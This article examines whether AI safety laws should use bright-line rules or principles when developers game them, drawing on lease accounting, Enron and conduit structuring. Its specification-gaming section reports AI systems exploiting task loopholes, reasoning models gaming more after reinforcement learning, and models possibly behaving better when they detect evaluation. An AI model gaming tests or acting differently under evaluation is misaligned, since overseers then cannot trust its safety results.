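# Principles or bright-line rules for AI safety requirements when developers have reason to game them

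## Bright-line rules, principles and the ways firms game them

AI safety requirements are duties that governments place on companies developing advanced AI models, with the aim of preventing severe harm. A requirement may oblige a developer to test a model before release, guard it against theft or report accidents. Lawmakers can word such a duty in two broad ways. A bright-line rule applies according to a number or a closed test that the rule-maker fixes in advance. A principle states a broad duty or objective, which people then apply by judgement. Compliance takes time and money under either wording, so developers have a reason to look for ways around it. The questions of which wording is harder to game and what kind of enforcement each one needs are old in accounting and tax but fairly new in AI.

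*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a chapter on regulating "frontier" AI (the most capable general-purpose systems), gives examples of a principle and a rule. The principle is that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure. The rule is that a developer must evaluate a frontier system for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. Traffic law can similarly tell drivers to "drive at a reasonable speed" or set a limit of 70 miles per hour. With the limit, drivers know beforehand what the law allows, and a camera can check whether they comply. With the principle, drivers must judge what speed is reasonable, and a court may later decide that they judged badly.

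Bright-line rules and principles are two ends of a range. Even the example rule has some principle left in it, since a developer can choose how hard to look for dangerous capabilities. Naming a test protocol would move it closer to a bright-line rule, and adding a pass mark would move it closer still. Schuett and colleagues therefore grade individual requirements rather than whole laws. As they described it in 2024, the European Union's AI Act contains both kinds. A threshold of 10^25 operations of training compute (the total arithmetic used to train a model) identifies models with "systemic risk", and their developers then have a broad duty to assess and mitigate that risk. Lawyers usually call a principle a "standard", which is confusing here because accountants use that word for the published document, whatever its style.

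### What each style costs to write and to apply

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) is the classic economic account of the choice between rules and principles. A rule typically takes more work to create, because the rule-maker has to decide beforehand what conduct to require. A principle leaves that work to the firm when it decides how to act, and to the adjudicator who later judges what the firm did, and they have to repeat it for each new case. The better choice therefore depends heavily on how often people will use the requirement.

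Suppose a regulator spends $2 million writing a precise testing rule, and each application costs the firm and the regulator a combined $10,000. A principle of "adequate testing" costs only $200,000 to write but $100,000 per application, mostly in expert time. The rule costs $1.8 million more to write but saves $90,000 per application, so it breaks even at the twentieth release. With 100 releases in the first year, the rule is far cheaper, at $3 million against $10.2 million. But if there are ten releases a year and the technology changes so fast that the regulator must rewrite the rule every year, the rule costs $2.1 million annually, while the principle costs $1.2 million in the first year and $1 million a year after that.

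Kaplow adds that firms are more likely to comply when they can easily find out what a rule requires than when they must guess how a court will apply a principle. He treats level of detail as a separate question, since a rule can be one line or a hundred pages long as long as its content is settled before the conduct takes place.

The analysis assumes that the cost of compliance is public knowledge, but in AI it mostly isn't. A developer knows far better than its regulator what a round of testing costs and what it would probably reveal. Under a principle, the developer can use that private knowledge to save money by arguing that the cheaper course was the reasonable one.

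### Four ways a requirement fails

Structuring means arranging a real transaction, product or training run to fall on the favourable side of a bright line without changing its substance. Everything the firm reports is true. Under former American merger accounting rules, for example, a company that acquired 90% of another by exchanging shares could qualify for "pooling of interests", which combined the two sets of books at their existing values. A company that acquired 89% had to record what it had bought at the price paid. The staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used this example in a 2003 study of principles-based accounting, which Congress had ordered after a run of corporate scandals. The staff complained that such tests let "financial engineers" comply technically while evading the intent of the rules.

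Governments also arrange their conduct to stay just outside a rule. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article by Winter and Bullock on how legal rules diverge from their purposes, describes what followed the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, so it was never strictly in orbit. The Soviets agreed to a tighter ban twelve years later.

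Firms can interpret principles in their own favour more easily than rules, because they can choose a convenient reading of a vague requirement or of the evidence about it. If a developer has a duty to test "adequately" and is behind schedule, its managers may decide that two weeks is adequate and that one alarming result was a fluke, and they may sincerely believe both. The SEC staff had this sort of problem in mind when they rejected what they called "principles-only" standards, which give companies and auditors too little structure for exercising judgement. They did not think rules removed the need for judgement, though. Once a rule has enough exceptions, someone has to judge which one applies.

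Misreporting is simpler than structuring. The firm misstates facts to appear to meet a requirement that it does not meet. Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen diesel scandal to illustrate how companies game rules, but it is an example of misreporting more than of structuring. Volkswagen installed software that recognised an emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test, and the company told regulators that the cars complied. Testing the cars on the road helped expose this, but setting the emissions limit at a better level would not have.

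A bright-line rule can become obsolete even if no one tries to avoid it, because technology changes and the line stops tracking the risk it stood for. In 1991, US export controls treated any computer that could exceed 195 million theoretical operations per second as a supercomputer. According to Winter and Bullock, the government raised the line six times as commercial machines improved, to 85,000 million in 2000. By then buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, yet the measure stayed in force until 2006.

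Thresholds based on training compute go out of date faster. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3 × 10^25 in a year at the slowest estimated rate, and less than 2 × 10^24 at the fastest.

Obsolescence and structuring can look identical from outside. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, among the techniques that can achieve comparable capability with less compute and so keep a model under a legal threshold. A developer that distils to stay under the threshold is structuring, but one that distils because small models are cheap to run is not. The useful test is whether the firm would have done the same thing if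 the threshold had been set elsewhere. Answering that usually takes internal documents or a comparison with firms that the threshold did not affect.

When a rule fails to cover something, firms can also use the gap to evade it. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 regulated digital copying devices but excluded recordings stored on computer drives. When the record industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court held that the Act did not cover the player. The court also observed, as Winter and Bullock report, that any manufacturer could now avoid the Act by passing the music through a computer first.

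### Specification gaming, in machines and in companies

Machine-learning researchers call this family of problems specification gaming, defined in Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues' *Specification gaming* (2020) as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The paper's examples come largely from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it according to the height of the red block's underside. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised its underside without stacking it on the blue block.

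Current AI systems still exploit loopholes. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, gave leading models eight kinds of task, each with a loophole, and every model exploited the loopholes at least some of the time in most of the settings. They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning that trained them to reason, and the trained versions gamed more often in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. The increase extended to tasks unlike those the models had trained on.

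Winter and Bullock apply the idea to law. A statute's purpose corresponds to what the researchers wanted, its text to the reward they wrote down, and its effects in practice to what the arm did. A company closely resembles the arm in its incentives. A developer's reward is revenue and a lead over its rivals, and safety duties reduce that reward because they take staff and computing time, delay releases, and sometimes keep a profitable model off the market. In *AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser and colleagues (2026) describe whole development pipelines organised around benchmarks and safety audits whose results competitors and the public can see. They argue that the measures degrade under that pressure.

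The parallel is weaker here because a company's lawyers generally know quite well what a safety law is for, while the robot arm had no access to what the researchers meant. A regulator can therefore hold the company to the law's purpose as well as its text, and much of the case for principles depends on this.

### When gaming pays

Take an invented developer that is planning a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations, under a law whose duties begin at 10^26. Complying would cost it $20 million in testing, audits and delay. Trimming the run to 0.95 × 10^26 would cost $3 million in engineering work and lost performance. Call the compliance cost saved *C* and the cost of restructuring *R*. Under a bright line, the firm restructures whenever

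*R* < *C*,

and this firm comes out $17 million ahead.

That inequality has no penalty term because the firm has not broken the law, so a billion-dollar fine or a hundred more inspectors would not change the result. The rule-maker has to change *R* or *C*. It can base the line on something that is expensive to alter, or phase the duties in so that a firm gains less by stopping just short. It can also redraw the line quickly. If the developer expects a 90% chance that a revised rule will catch the trimmed run before any savings arrive, the expected saving drops to $2 million, less than the $3 million it would spend to get it. The rule-maker could also adopt a general anti-avoidance rule, a broad provision used in tax law that denies the benefit of arrangements that meet the detailed rules but defeat their purpose.

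Bright-line rules still require checks for false reporting. Suppose the developer trains at 1.1 × 10^26 and reports 0.95 × 10^26, saving the full $20 million. A $50 million fine and audits with an even chance of catching the lie would deter it, because the expected penalty of $25 million exceeds the saving. Auditors need good records more than subtle judgement, but they also need an agreed way to count compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for this, partly to make the count harder to game, and concedes that grey areas are inevitable.

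Now replace the line with a duty to test adequately, and let the developer save the same $20 million by testing thinly. Call this gain *G*, the chance of an adverse finding *p* and the penalty *F*. The duty deters the firm only if

*p* × *F* > *G*.

The chance *p* is the chance that the regulator looks multiplied by the chance that it then wins the argument that the testing was inadequate. If those are 20% and 50%, *p* is 10%. A $100 million fine then has an expected cost of $10 million, half of the $20 million the developer gains by cutting the tests, so the developer cuts them. To deter it, *p* would have to exceed 20% or the fine would have to exceed $200 million. If the developer's lawyers compile plausible reasons that halve the regulator's chance of winning, the necessary fine doubles to $400 million. If the statute caps fines at $10 million, the duty cannot deter this developer even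 if every breach leads to a finding.

So enforcing a principle requires expert inspectors with access to internal records, tribunals willing to say that a company's judgement was wrong, and penalties in proportion to what the company stood to gain. That is expensive. Schuett and colleagues recommend that regulators start with principles for frontier AI, on the condition that governments oversee developers closely and urgently build up regulatory capacity.

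Gaming is also easier to detect in statistics under a bright-line rule than under a principle. Firms that structure their activity to avoid a rule tend to bunch just below the line, where a researcher can count them. Under a principle, a firm can shade its compliance by cutting corners slightly, which is hard to see in any statistics. A little corner-cutting pays even where a lot would not. Dropping a quarter of the tests, for example, might save our developer $5 million and carry only a 2% chance of an adverse finding. With a $100 million fine, the expected cost is $2 million.

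The analysis so far treats firms as purely calculating, but real companies also fear scandal and lawsuits, and some of their employees care about safety for its own sake. A cautious firm may do more than a vague duty requires. Schuett and colleagues expect that under principles some companies will over-comply and others will under-comply, depending on their appetite for risk.

### Why look at accounting

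AI safety law is too new to have a long record of data on these inequalities, but accounting has decades of it. Thousands of companies apply the same published standards every year, outside auditors check the records, and researchers know fairly well how managers gain from flattering figures, through bonuses, easier loan terms and a higher share price. The two styles can also be compared, because the SEC staff found both rules-based and more principles-based standards within American accounting. The staff judged many of the international standards to be rules-based as well, and others so general that they counted as principles-only, although many people had held up the international standards as the principles-based alternative.

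The staff preferred something in between, with standards that state an objective, give enough detail to apply it, and leave out percentage tests. They acknowledged that nobody could test this approach directly before adopting it, so their recommendation rests on economic reasoning and professional experience. Congress had just required chief executives to certify their accounts and had set up a new body to inspect auditors. The staff thought that without these enforcement reforms, their approach would bring smaller benefits at higher cost.

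The comparison with accounting may not hold for AI. The quantities in accounting tests keep their meaning over time, since 90% of a company's shares was much the same stake in 1970 as in 2000, but the meaning of a given amount of training compute changes within a year or two. An AI rule-maker will have to keep moving its thresholds for reasons unrelated to gaming, so how long an accounting threshold lasts is a poor guide to how long a compute threshold will.

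AI also differs from accounting in that the product itself can take part in the gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues report that models sometimes verbalise awareness that someone is evaluating them. If such a model behaved better under test than in use, its developer could file an honest safety report that was wrong. Models may also help developers find loopholes. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, which concerns AI systems working for governments, warns that the law will always have gaps and that "clever AIs will be good at finding them". A developer with that kind of help would spend less on finding a way under a line, which lowers *R* and makes restructuring worthwhile more often.

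## Lease accounting and the 75% and 90% tests

A company that needs an aircraft can borrow money to buy one, or it can lease one for a fixed number of years. The two deals can be almost the same, since in both the company gets to use the aircraft and owes payments it cannot cancel. But for decades, company accounts showed loans as debt on the balance sheet (the statement of what a company owns and owes) and mentioned most leases only in the notes at the back.

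*Economic Consequences of Accounting Standards* (Imhoff and Thomas, 1988) explains that managers had good reasons to prefer reporting leases in the notes. Loan agreements often contain covenants, which limit accounting ratios such as debt to equity, and a company that breaches one is in default even if it has never missed a payment. Managers' pay often depends on accounting returns too. Recording a lease on the balance sheet raises a company's debt and usually lowers its profit in the early years, so the ratios get worse even though the company pays the same cash.

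Suppose a firm has $2 million of debt, $2 million of equity and a loan covenant that caps its ratio of debt to equity at 1.25. If it signs a lease and must record $0.9 million of new debt, the ratio rises from 1.0 to 1.45 and the bank can demand early repayment. If the lease is disclosed only in the notes to the accounts, the ratio doesn't change. Real companies owed large sums on leases. The drugstore chain Walgreen showed no debt on its balance sheet in the mid-2000s but owed $19.3 billion in lease payments over the following 25 years, mainly on its stores, according to the press article *How Leases Play A Shadowy Role In Accounting*.

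### The four tests of 1976

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes American accounting standards, tried to separate disguised purchases from ordinary rentals in a 1976 standard called SFAS 13. A company had to record a lease as an asset and a debt, and call it a "capital lease", if the lease met any one of four tests:

- the lease transferred ownership to the company by the end of its term;
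- the company had an option to buy the asset at a bargain price;
- the term was at least 75% of the asset's estimated economic life;
- the present value of the minimum lease payments was at least 90% of the asset's fair value.

Any other lease was an "operating lease". The company reported the rent as an expense each year and put nothing on the balance sheet.

Take a machine worth $1,000,000 with an eight-year life. A company leases it for five years, pays at the end of each year and has no right to keep or buy it. Five years is 62.5% of the machine's life, so the lease passes under the 75% test and only the 90% test is left. At a discount rate of 8%, five annual payments of one dollar are worth 3.9927 dollars today. The present value of the lease is therefore

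annual payment × 3.9927.

If the company pays $226,000 a year, the present value of the payments is $902,352, or 90.2% of the machine's value, and the company records that amount as debt. The parties can avoid this by lowering the rent by $1,000 a year, which reduces the present value to $898,360, or 89.8%, so the company records no debt.

They may not even need to change the rent, because the result of the test depends on estimates. If the company can justify a discount rate of 8.2% instead of 8%, the $226,000 lease comes out at 89.8%. The 75% test similarly depends on an estimate of how long the machine will last. SFAS 13 therefore left some room for self-serving interpretation, but the main attraction was that a company could stay below the thresholds with honest numbers, which gave an auditor no grounds to object.

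### What companies did about it

Before SFAS 13, most companies with large capital leases already disclosed the present value of those leases in a footnote. The new standard mostly moved that figure onto the balance sheet. If investors and lenders had already been adjusting for it, companies would have had little reason to react.

Companies reacted a great deal to the lease standard. Imhoff and Thomas followed American companies through three two-year periods, before, during and after the changeover, with 1,987 observations. The more leases a company had reported in its footnote, the more its capital leases shrank as the standard took effect. Only about 45 cents of each extra dollar of footnoted leases reached the balance sheet.

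A change in tax law, or trouble in airlines and retailing, where leasing is heaviest, might have produced the same pattern. To guard against this, Imhoff and Thomas matched 79 heavy users of capital leases with 79 light users of similar size and indebtedness in the same industries. During the changeover, the heavy users' capital leases fell by a median of 6.8% of other assets, nearly half their starting level. The median fall among the light users was 0.9%. Scheduled payments on operating leases rose by 4.6% of other assets for the heavy users and 1.1% for the light ones. At the median, the rise in operating-lease payments offset 69% of the fall in capital-lease payments. Companies replaced some of the remainder with finance other than leasing.

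This is good evidence that the standard changed behaviour, but it is less conclusive about structuring, because Imhoff and Thomas worked from annual reports and not from the contracts. Some of the new operating leases were probably the old deals with the terms trimmed, but others must have moved real risk to the owner. When a company signs for five years instead of seven, the owner bears more of the risk that the machine will be worth less than expected when the lease ends.

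The FASB first gave companies until 1981 to record their existing leases, after they complained that an earlier deadline would put them in breach of loan agreements. The SEC, which oversees the accounts of listed companies, cut the grace period to two years, with extra time for companies that still had breaches to settle. The FASB then kept amending its lease rules, and by 1988 it had issued thirteen more pronouncements on them.

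None of this stopped the practice. The SEC's *Staff Report on Off-Balance Sheet Arrangements, Special Purpose Entities and Related Issues* (2005) described leases clustering at terms that "approach, but do not cross" the bright lines. By then lease structuring had become an industry, with lawyers, banks, accountants and insurers selling help. The staff estimated from the filings of 200 companies that American listed companies had committed about $1.25 trillion to operating leases, compared with $45 billion to capital leases.

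The $1.25 trillion shows how much was at stake in the classification, but it doesn't measure avoidance, although people often quote it as if it did. It includes ordinary rentals that no sensible test would treat as purchases. It also adds up future payments without discounting them. If companies paid in ten equal yearly instalments, an 8% rate would cut the total by about a third. The estimate is also rough, because more than four-fifths of it comes from multiplying the leases of 100 randomly chosen companies by 100.

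The SEC staff also thought critics would have held SFAS 13 in much higher regard if companies had kept signing the kinds of lease that existed when the FASB wrote it. The tests may have sorted the leases of 1976 quite well, but they sorted later leases badly because companies had designed those leases around the tests. Any numerical threshold is open to the same problem.

### The same question without percentages

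One obvious remedy was to drop the percentages, which the international standard of the time, IAS 17, had never used. Its tests were whether a lease ran for the "major part" of an asset's life and whether the payments came to "substantially all" of its value. Companies in many countries used IAS 17 while American companies used the percentages, so the two approaches can be compared.

*Financial Reporting Outcomes under Rules-Based and Principles-Based Accounting Standards* (Collins and colleagues, 2012) compares lease accounting under the American and international standards, using data for 2007 to 2009 on some of the world's largest companies, 32 under each standard. In 2009, the average share of a company's leasing recorded as capital leases was 9% under the American standard and 14% under the international one, and the medians were 3% and 10%. Ten of the 32 companies using the American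 standard recorded no capital leases, compared with four of the 32 using the international one. The two groups leased about equally heavily, so the difference doesn't come from one group leasing less.

Collins and colleagues found little sign that companies applied the vague test inconsistently, as defenders of bright lines had warned they would, and some evidence that results varied less under the international standard. A plausible reason is that a company with a lease covering 74% of an asset's life was safe under SFAS 13 but left itself a margin under IAS 17, because an auditor or regulator might disagree with its judgment. Laboratory experiments with accountants are consistent with this explanation.

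However, sixty-four companies is a small sample, and the two groups differed in more than the vagueness of their accounting standards. They mostly came from different countries with different courts and tax rules, and under IAS 17 companies also had to consider whether an asset was so specialised that only they could use it. Even under the vaguer standard, the average company kept 86% of its leasing off the balance sheet. Much of that was no doubt ordinary rental, but companies still had just as much to gain from winning an argument over a doubtful lease.

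### The repair of 2016 to 2019

After the SEC staff recommended a rethink, the FASB and its international counterpart, the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), worked together on leases for about a decade. Kabureck (2016), an IASB member, argued against responding to workarounds, such as "89.9% versus 90%", with more detailed rules, because each new rule creates another opportunity for a workaround.

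In 2016 the boards issued new lease standards, IFRS 16 internationally and ASC 842 in the United States, which took effect for most listed companies in 2019. Both require companies to record nearly every lease longer than 12 months as a liability, with a matching asset for the right to use the property. McKinsey's *A welcome change in lease-accounting rules* forecast that reported debt in industries such as retail and travel would rise by 30% to 60%.

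The IASB abolished the old classification for companies that lease assets from others, while the FASB kept it for the income statement (Christensen, 2023, *An Evaluation of the Informativeness of the Dual-Classification System for Leases*). American companies still sort their leases into operating leases and "finance leases", the new name for capital leases. The wording of ASC 842 is now close to that of IAS 17, with "major part" and "substantially all" in place of percentages. But the FASB's guidance adds that 75% and 90% are one reasonable way to read those phrases. In practice, this makes the old thresholds a safe harbour, a course of conduct that the rule-maker accepts as compliant.

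The percentages survived, then, but the reward for staying below them mostly did not. For the machine lease the change looks like this:

| | $225,000 a year | $226,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Present value as a share of the machine's value | 89.8% | 90.2% |
| Debt recorded under SFAS 13 | none | $902,352 |
| Lease liability recorded under ASC 842 | $898,360 | $902,352 |
| First-year expense under ASC 842 | $225,000 | about $252,700 |

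An extra $1,000 of annual rent used to add $902,352 to recorded debt. It now adds $3,992 to the lease liability, the present value of the extra payments.

A smaller reward remains in the income statement, and for some managers it favors finance leases. A finance lease's cost is recorded as depreciation and interest, while an operating lease's is recorded as rent. A manager whose bonus depends on profit before depreciation and interest would gladly pay the extra $1,000 to get a finance lease, because the whole $226,000 is then excluded from that profit figure. Christensen, Linsmeier and Wangerin (2025) found in *Do Reporting Incentives and Consequences Change under the New Lease Accounting Standard?* that companies with such income targets used fewer operating leases both before and after the reform.

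### Short leases and variable rents

The new standards still have two gaps. Companies can keep leases of 12 months or less off the balance sheet, along with most rent that varies with use or sales. Suppose the machine's owner agrees to $150,000 a year in fixed rent plus an hourly usage charge that both sides expect to total $76,000 a year. The expected cost is still $226,000 a year, but the recorded liability falls from $902,352 to about $599,000.

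The second gap exists because companies objected to counting variable rent. The FASB and IASB proposed counting it in 2010, reasoning that both parties to a lease usually have some idea of how much it will be. Companies replied that they could not estimate it reliably, and the FASB agreed to leave it out. In *Variable Leases under ASC 842*, an early draft of their study, Heese, Shin and Wang (2023) tested that claim on large and mid-sized American listed companies. They found that variable rent was about as predictable from year to year as fixed rent. When a company's revenue fell sharply, by about half on average, its variable rent fell by only 7%.

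Most of the evidence on whether companies have exploited the gaps is American, and most of it suggests that some have. In the final version of their study, Heese, Shin and Wang (2025) report that companies had lower fixed commitments and higher variable rent after the change, which they interpret as a sign that companies substituted one for the other. Counting the variable rent would raise the average company's debt by 7.1%. Christensen, Linsmeier and Wangerin found that companies whose borrowing costs are sensitive to their debt levels shortened the fixed payment period on new operating leases. The IASB's *Review of academic literature* (2025) reports that the reduction was 22%. Cutting the five-year machine lease to four years, a 20% reduction, would lower the liability by about $154,000.

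The IASB review also covers older studies. Yoon (2022) examined 1,640 American listed companies and found that, among those that leased heavily or had little debt, short-term and variable rent rose from 9% of rental expense in 2018 to 24% in 2019. Ma and Thomas (2023) studied 1,742 companies and found more short leases, fewer long ones and more outright purchases.

Some of the jump from 9% to 24% in one year may reflect better bookkeeping rather than avoidance. Heese and colleagues raised this possibility in their draft. To comply with ASC 842, companies had to collect their lease contracts in databases, and in doing so some may have noticed that figures they had been reporting as fixed commitments included variable rent. Two findings supported this explanation. Financially distressed companies, which had the most to gain from hiding debt, did not cut their fixed commitments by more than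 healthy ones did. The remaining commitments also moved less with revenue, as they would if companies had removed the variable part. The researchers concluded in the draft that compliance explained the decline, but in the published version they describe it as substitution.

High variable rent alone is not evidence of avoidance. It made up 77% of Southwest Airlines' lease costs and 48% of Delta's in 2018, but airports commonly charge for gates and counters according to passenger traffic.

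Other companies responded by borrowing less. Ferreira, Landsman and Rountree (2026), in *Capital Structure Effects Associated with the New Lease Accounting Standard*, found that companies affected by ASC 842 cut their non-lease debt by 7% to 10% relative to unaffected companies. The cuts were concentrated among companies whose loan covenants follow whatever accounting rules are in force, so the newly recorded leases counted against their debt limits. A company that repays loans to stay within a covenant has actually reduced its debt, which is roughly what the lender wanted.

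Some of the real changes were costly. Li and Venkatachalam (2024), also in the IASB review, compared 14 listed airlines with 14 private ones and found that the listed airlines reduced operating leases by about 7% to 10% and bought aircraft instead. The listed airlines lost some of the flexibility that leasing had provided and ended up with more idle capacity and shorter routes.

There is less evidence on IFRS 16. Onie, Spiropoulos and Wells (2025) studied 148 large Australian companies and found that all groups reduced their operating-lease commitments after the IASB issued the standard. The heaviest users of leases reduced their commitments least, and companies with more debt did not reduce theirs more, which is not what one would expect if fear of breaching debt covenants were driving the change.

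### Removing the payoff and blurring the line

IAS 17 used a vague test but still let companies benefit from staying under it. A company that persuaded its auditor that 80% of an asset's life was not the "major part" kept the whole debt off its balance sheet, so the standard's effect depended on how often auditors and regulators were willing to disagree. ASC 842 still lets companies use the exact percentages from 1976, but a lease at 89.8% now produces almost the same liability as one at 90.2%, whether or not anyone challenges how the company classified it.

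Enforcement still matters after such a reform, because the size of the liability depends on judgements about how long the company will keep renting and which discount rate to use. One study in the IASB review found that three airlines using similar assets in similar ways had settled on different lease terms and so reported different liabilities. Another, by Altamuro, Chen and Li (2024), compared American companies with companies in 28 other jurisdictions and found that their accounts became more comparable after the reform, most noticeably where accounting enforcement was stronger. The boards also limited the variable-rent gap with a principle that companies must count payments that are fixed "in substance", whatever the contract calls them.

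Abolishing a distinction can also remove useful information. In the United States and some other countries, bankruptcy and tax law treat the two kinds of lease differently, so investors could learn something from the accounting label about what would happen if the company failed. Christensen compared companies in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States and found that where the label had matched such legal differences, the gap between buying and selling prices for shares widened after IFRS 16 removed the label. Traders usually widen that gap when they feel less well informed. The FASB kept the label but removed most of the reward attached to it. That was probably the better choice for American investors.

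An AI regulator would find this remedy harder to copy. Companies disliked recording leases mainly because of how the debt looked, and they could afford the paperwork. Huang and colleagues (2024), cited in the IASB review, estimated the extra labour at about $450,000 for an average company. The boards could therefore extend the duty to nearly everyone. Safety testing and security are expensive for developers of every size, so removing a compute threshold and applying the full duties to all would impose costs that small, low-risk firms could not afford. Phasing the duties in would make the step smaller, but the regulator should still expect developers to lobby for exemptions and then, as companies did with variable rent, look closely at using them.

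## Enron, Lehman and the tests for keeping debt off the balance sheet

A lease keeps the debt on one aircraft or shop out of a company's accounts, but a company can keep out much more debt by setting up a separate legal entity that owns assets and borrows against them. These special-purpose entities have ordinary uses, such as pooling unpaid customer bills from many businesses so that investors can lend against them. Accounting rules set out when the company behind an entity must "consolidate" it, meaning it adds the entity's assets and debts to its own as if the two were one business.

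In the 1990s, American accountants let a company leave an entity off its balance sheet if an independent owner controlled the entity and had invested equity worth at least 3% of its assets. That money had to stay at risk throughout. If the owner invested $3 million in an entity with $100 million of assets and a bank lent the other $97 million, the company reported none of the debt, but if the owner invested only $2.9 million, the company had to report all of it.

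### Enron's entities

Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002), in *Report of Investigation*, examined how Enron, a Texas energy company, used such entities before it went bankrupt in December 2001. The three, a committee of Enron's own board, could not compel testimony, and several of the people most involved refused to talk to them. Their account is therefore more reliable about what the deals were than about why people made them.

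Enron ran a partnership called JEDI jointly with California's public pension fund, and because the two shared control, Enron left JEDI's debt off its balance sheet. In 1997 Enron wanted to buy the fund out so that the fund would invest in a larger partnership, so it needed a new partner in JEDI. It helped Michael Kopper, an employee in its finance department, set up an entity called Chewco to buy the stake. To stay off Enron's books, Chewco needed an outside owner with 3% at risk. Enron and Kopper could not find one, so they financed the purchase almost entirely with debt. Kopper put in $125,000, which is 3% of about $4.2 million, while JEDI had started as a $500 million venture. Enron left both Chewco and JEDI off its books anyway.

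A second entity failed the same test. Enron had set it up in 1999 to protect itself against a fall in its shares of an internet company, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounting. Andersen's chief executive later told Congress that the firm had simply been wrong. In November 2001 Enron corrected its accounts for both failures:

| | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
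| Net income first reported | $105m | $703m | $893m | $979m |
| Reduction in net income | $28m | $133m | $248m | $99m |
| Debt added | $711m | $561m | $685m | $628m |

The corrections removed about 19% of the profit Enron had reported over the four years. Enron had misreported its finances by treating the entities as meeting a test that they failed. It is less clear whether anyone intended this. Powers and colleagues noted that Enron had every incentive to get Chewco right, and they could not tell whether carelessness or Kopper's own interests explained the failure. Kopper and a friend received more than $10 million when Enron bought back Chewco's stake.

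The Raptors, a group of entities Enron set up in 2000, were closer to structuring. Their outside equity came from a partnership managed by Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, and Enron supplied most of the rest in its own shares. The Raptors promised to compensate Enron if certain investments lost value. A hedge normally moves a risk to somebody else, but this compensation would have come from Enron's own shares. In the second half of 2000, the Raptors accounted for $532 million of Enron's $650 million pre-tax profit. When the investments and Enron's share price fell together, the Raptors could not pay.

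Enron's November correction did not include the Raptors. Powers and colleagues still considered the Raptors' accounting improper because the hedges transferred no real risk, and they believed it had inflated earnings by almost $1 billion over five quarters.

Enron also sold interests in seven assets to Fastow's partnerships near the end of two quarters in 1999, and bought five of them back after those quarters closed. The partnerships made a profit on every deal, even when the asset seemed to have lost value. In three cases the committee found some evidence that Enron had promised beforehand to cover any loss, which would mean that no real sale took place. The committee thought some of the repurchases might have innocent explanations.

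Most of the damage that the committee traced at Enron came from breaking rules, although people often cite Enron as proof that a company can mislead investors while obeying every rule. The 3% test still deserves some of the blame. If Enron had found a genuine outsider to put up 3% of Chewco, it could lawfully have kept JEDI's debt off its balance sheet, and investors would have been no better informed.

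### A new test and a note to get round it

Enron's collapse led to the SEC staff's 2003 study of principles-based accounting. Benston, Bromwich and Wagenhofer (2006), in *Principles- Versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, quote the staff's complaint that rules-based standards often provide "a roadmap to avoidance". The staff preferred what they called "objectives-oriented" standards, which state an objective, give enough detail to apply it and contain no percentage tests. They also wanted each standard to follow from a consistent conceptual framework and make few exceptions. Benston and colleagues called this a wish list that any standard setter would subscribe to, since it left open how much detail was enough.

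The FASB agreed with almost all of the study in 2004. By then it had replaced the 3% test with another calculation. Under FIN 46, issued in January 2003, a company had to consolidate an entity if it stood to absorb a majority of the entity's expected losses or receive a majority of its expected returns. If one party stood to absorb most of the losses and another to receive most of the returns, the one absorbing the losses had to consolidate.

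The rule mattered most to banks that ran "conduits", which buy customer bills and similar assets from companies and pay for them by issuing short-term debt. The bank earns fees and covers losses. Citigroup's conduits held about $55 billion and Bank One's $39.5 billion, according to CFO magazine. The banks wanted to keep these assets off their balance sheets because including them would have required capital worth 8% of the total and lowered the banks' profitability ratios.

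They considered several ways out. If three or more banks merged their conduits into a joint venture, for example, no single bank would have a majority of anything. The method that caught on was to sell an outside investor a small "expected-loss note", which absorbed the first losses. A simplified example shows why it worked. Suppose a conduit holds $1 billion of assets, an investor buys a $5 million note, and the bank covers any losses beyond that:

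| Outcome | Chance | Total loss | Investor loses | Bank loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good year | 71% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Poor year | 28% | $5m | $5m | $0 |
| Severe year | 1% | $60m | $5m | $55m |
| Expected loss | | $2.0m | $1.45m | $0.55m |

The investor bears almost three-quarters of the expected loss, so it has to put the whole $1 billion on its balance sheet. But in a severe year, the bank loses eleven times as much as the investor.

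GlobalCapital's *Expected Loss Notes Could Solve CDO Consolidation Puzzle* reported that accountants and the people who designed such deals were working on ways to pass most of the downside risk to hedge funds, which would then have to consolidate the entities. By the autumn of 2003, HSBC, Citigroup, Mellon, Fleet and Royal Bank of Canada had restructured at least some of their conduits in this way.

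Mellon's conduit held $1.2 billion of assets and had never come close to a loss in twelve years, so its manager first estimated its expected loss at zero. The accountants would not accept that. The manager's team then assumed that every asset whose credit rating fell would default, simulated thousands of combinations of defaults and losses, and estimated an expected loss below 0.1% of the assets, or less than $1.2 million. Mellon's auditors accepted this estimate, which determined who reported the conduit's assets.

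The notes were also cheap. In CFO's illustration, with expected losses of 0.2% and a 25% return to the note's buyer, the extra cost was $50,000 a year on $100 million of assets. Consolidating those assets would have required the bank to hold $8 million of capital, on which it would have had to earn $800,000 a year if shareholders expected a 10% return. *R* was therefore a small fraction of *C*, in the notation used earlier for a firm deciding whether to restructure.

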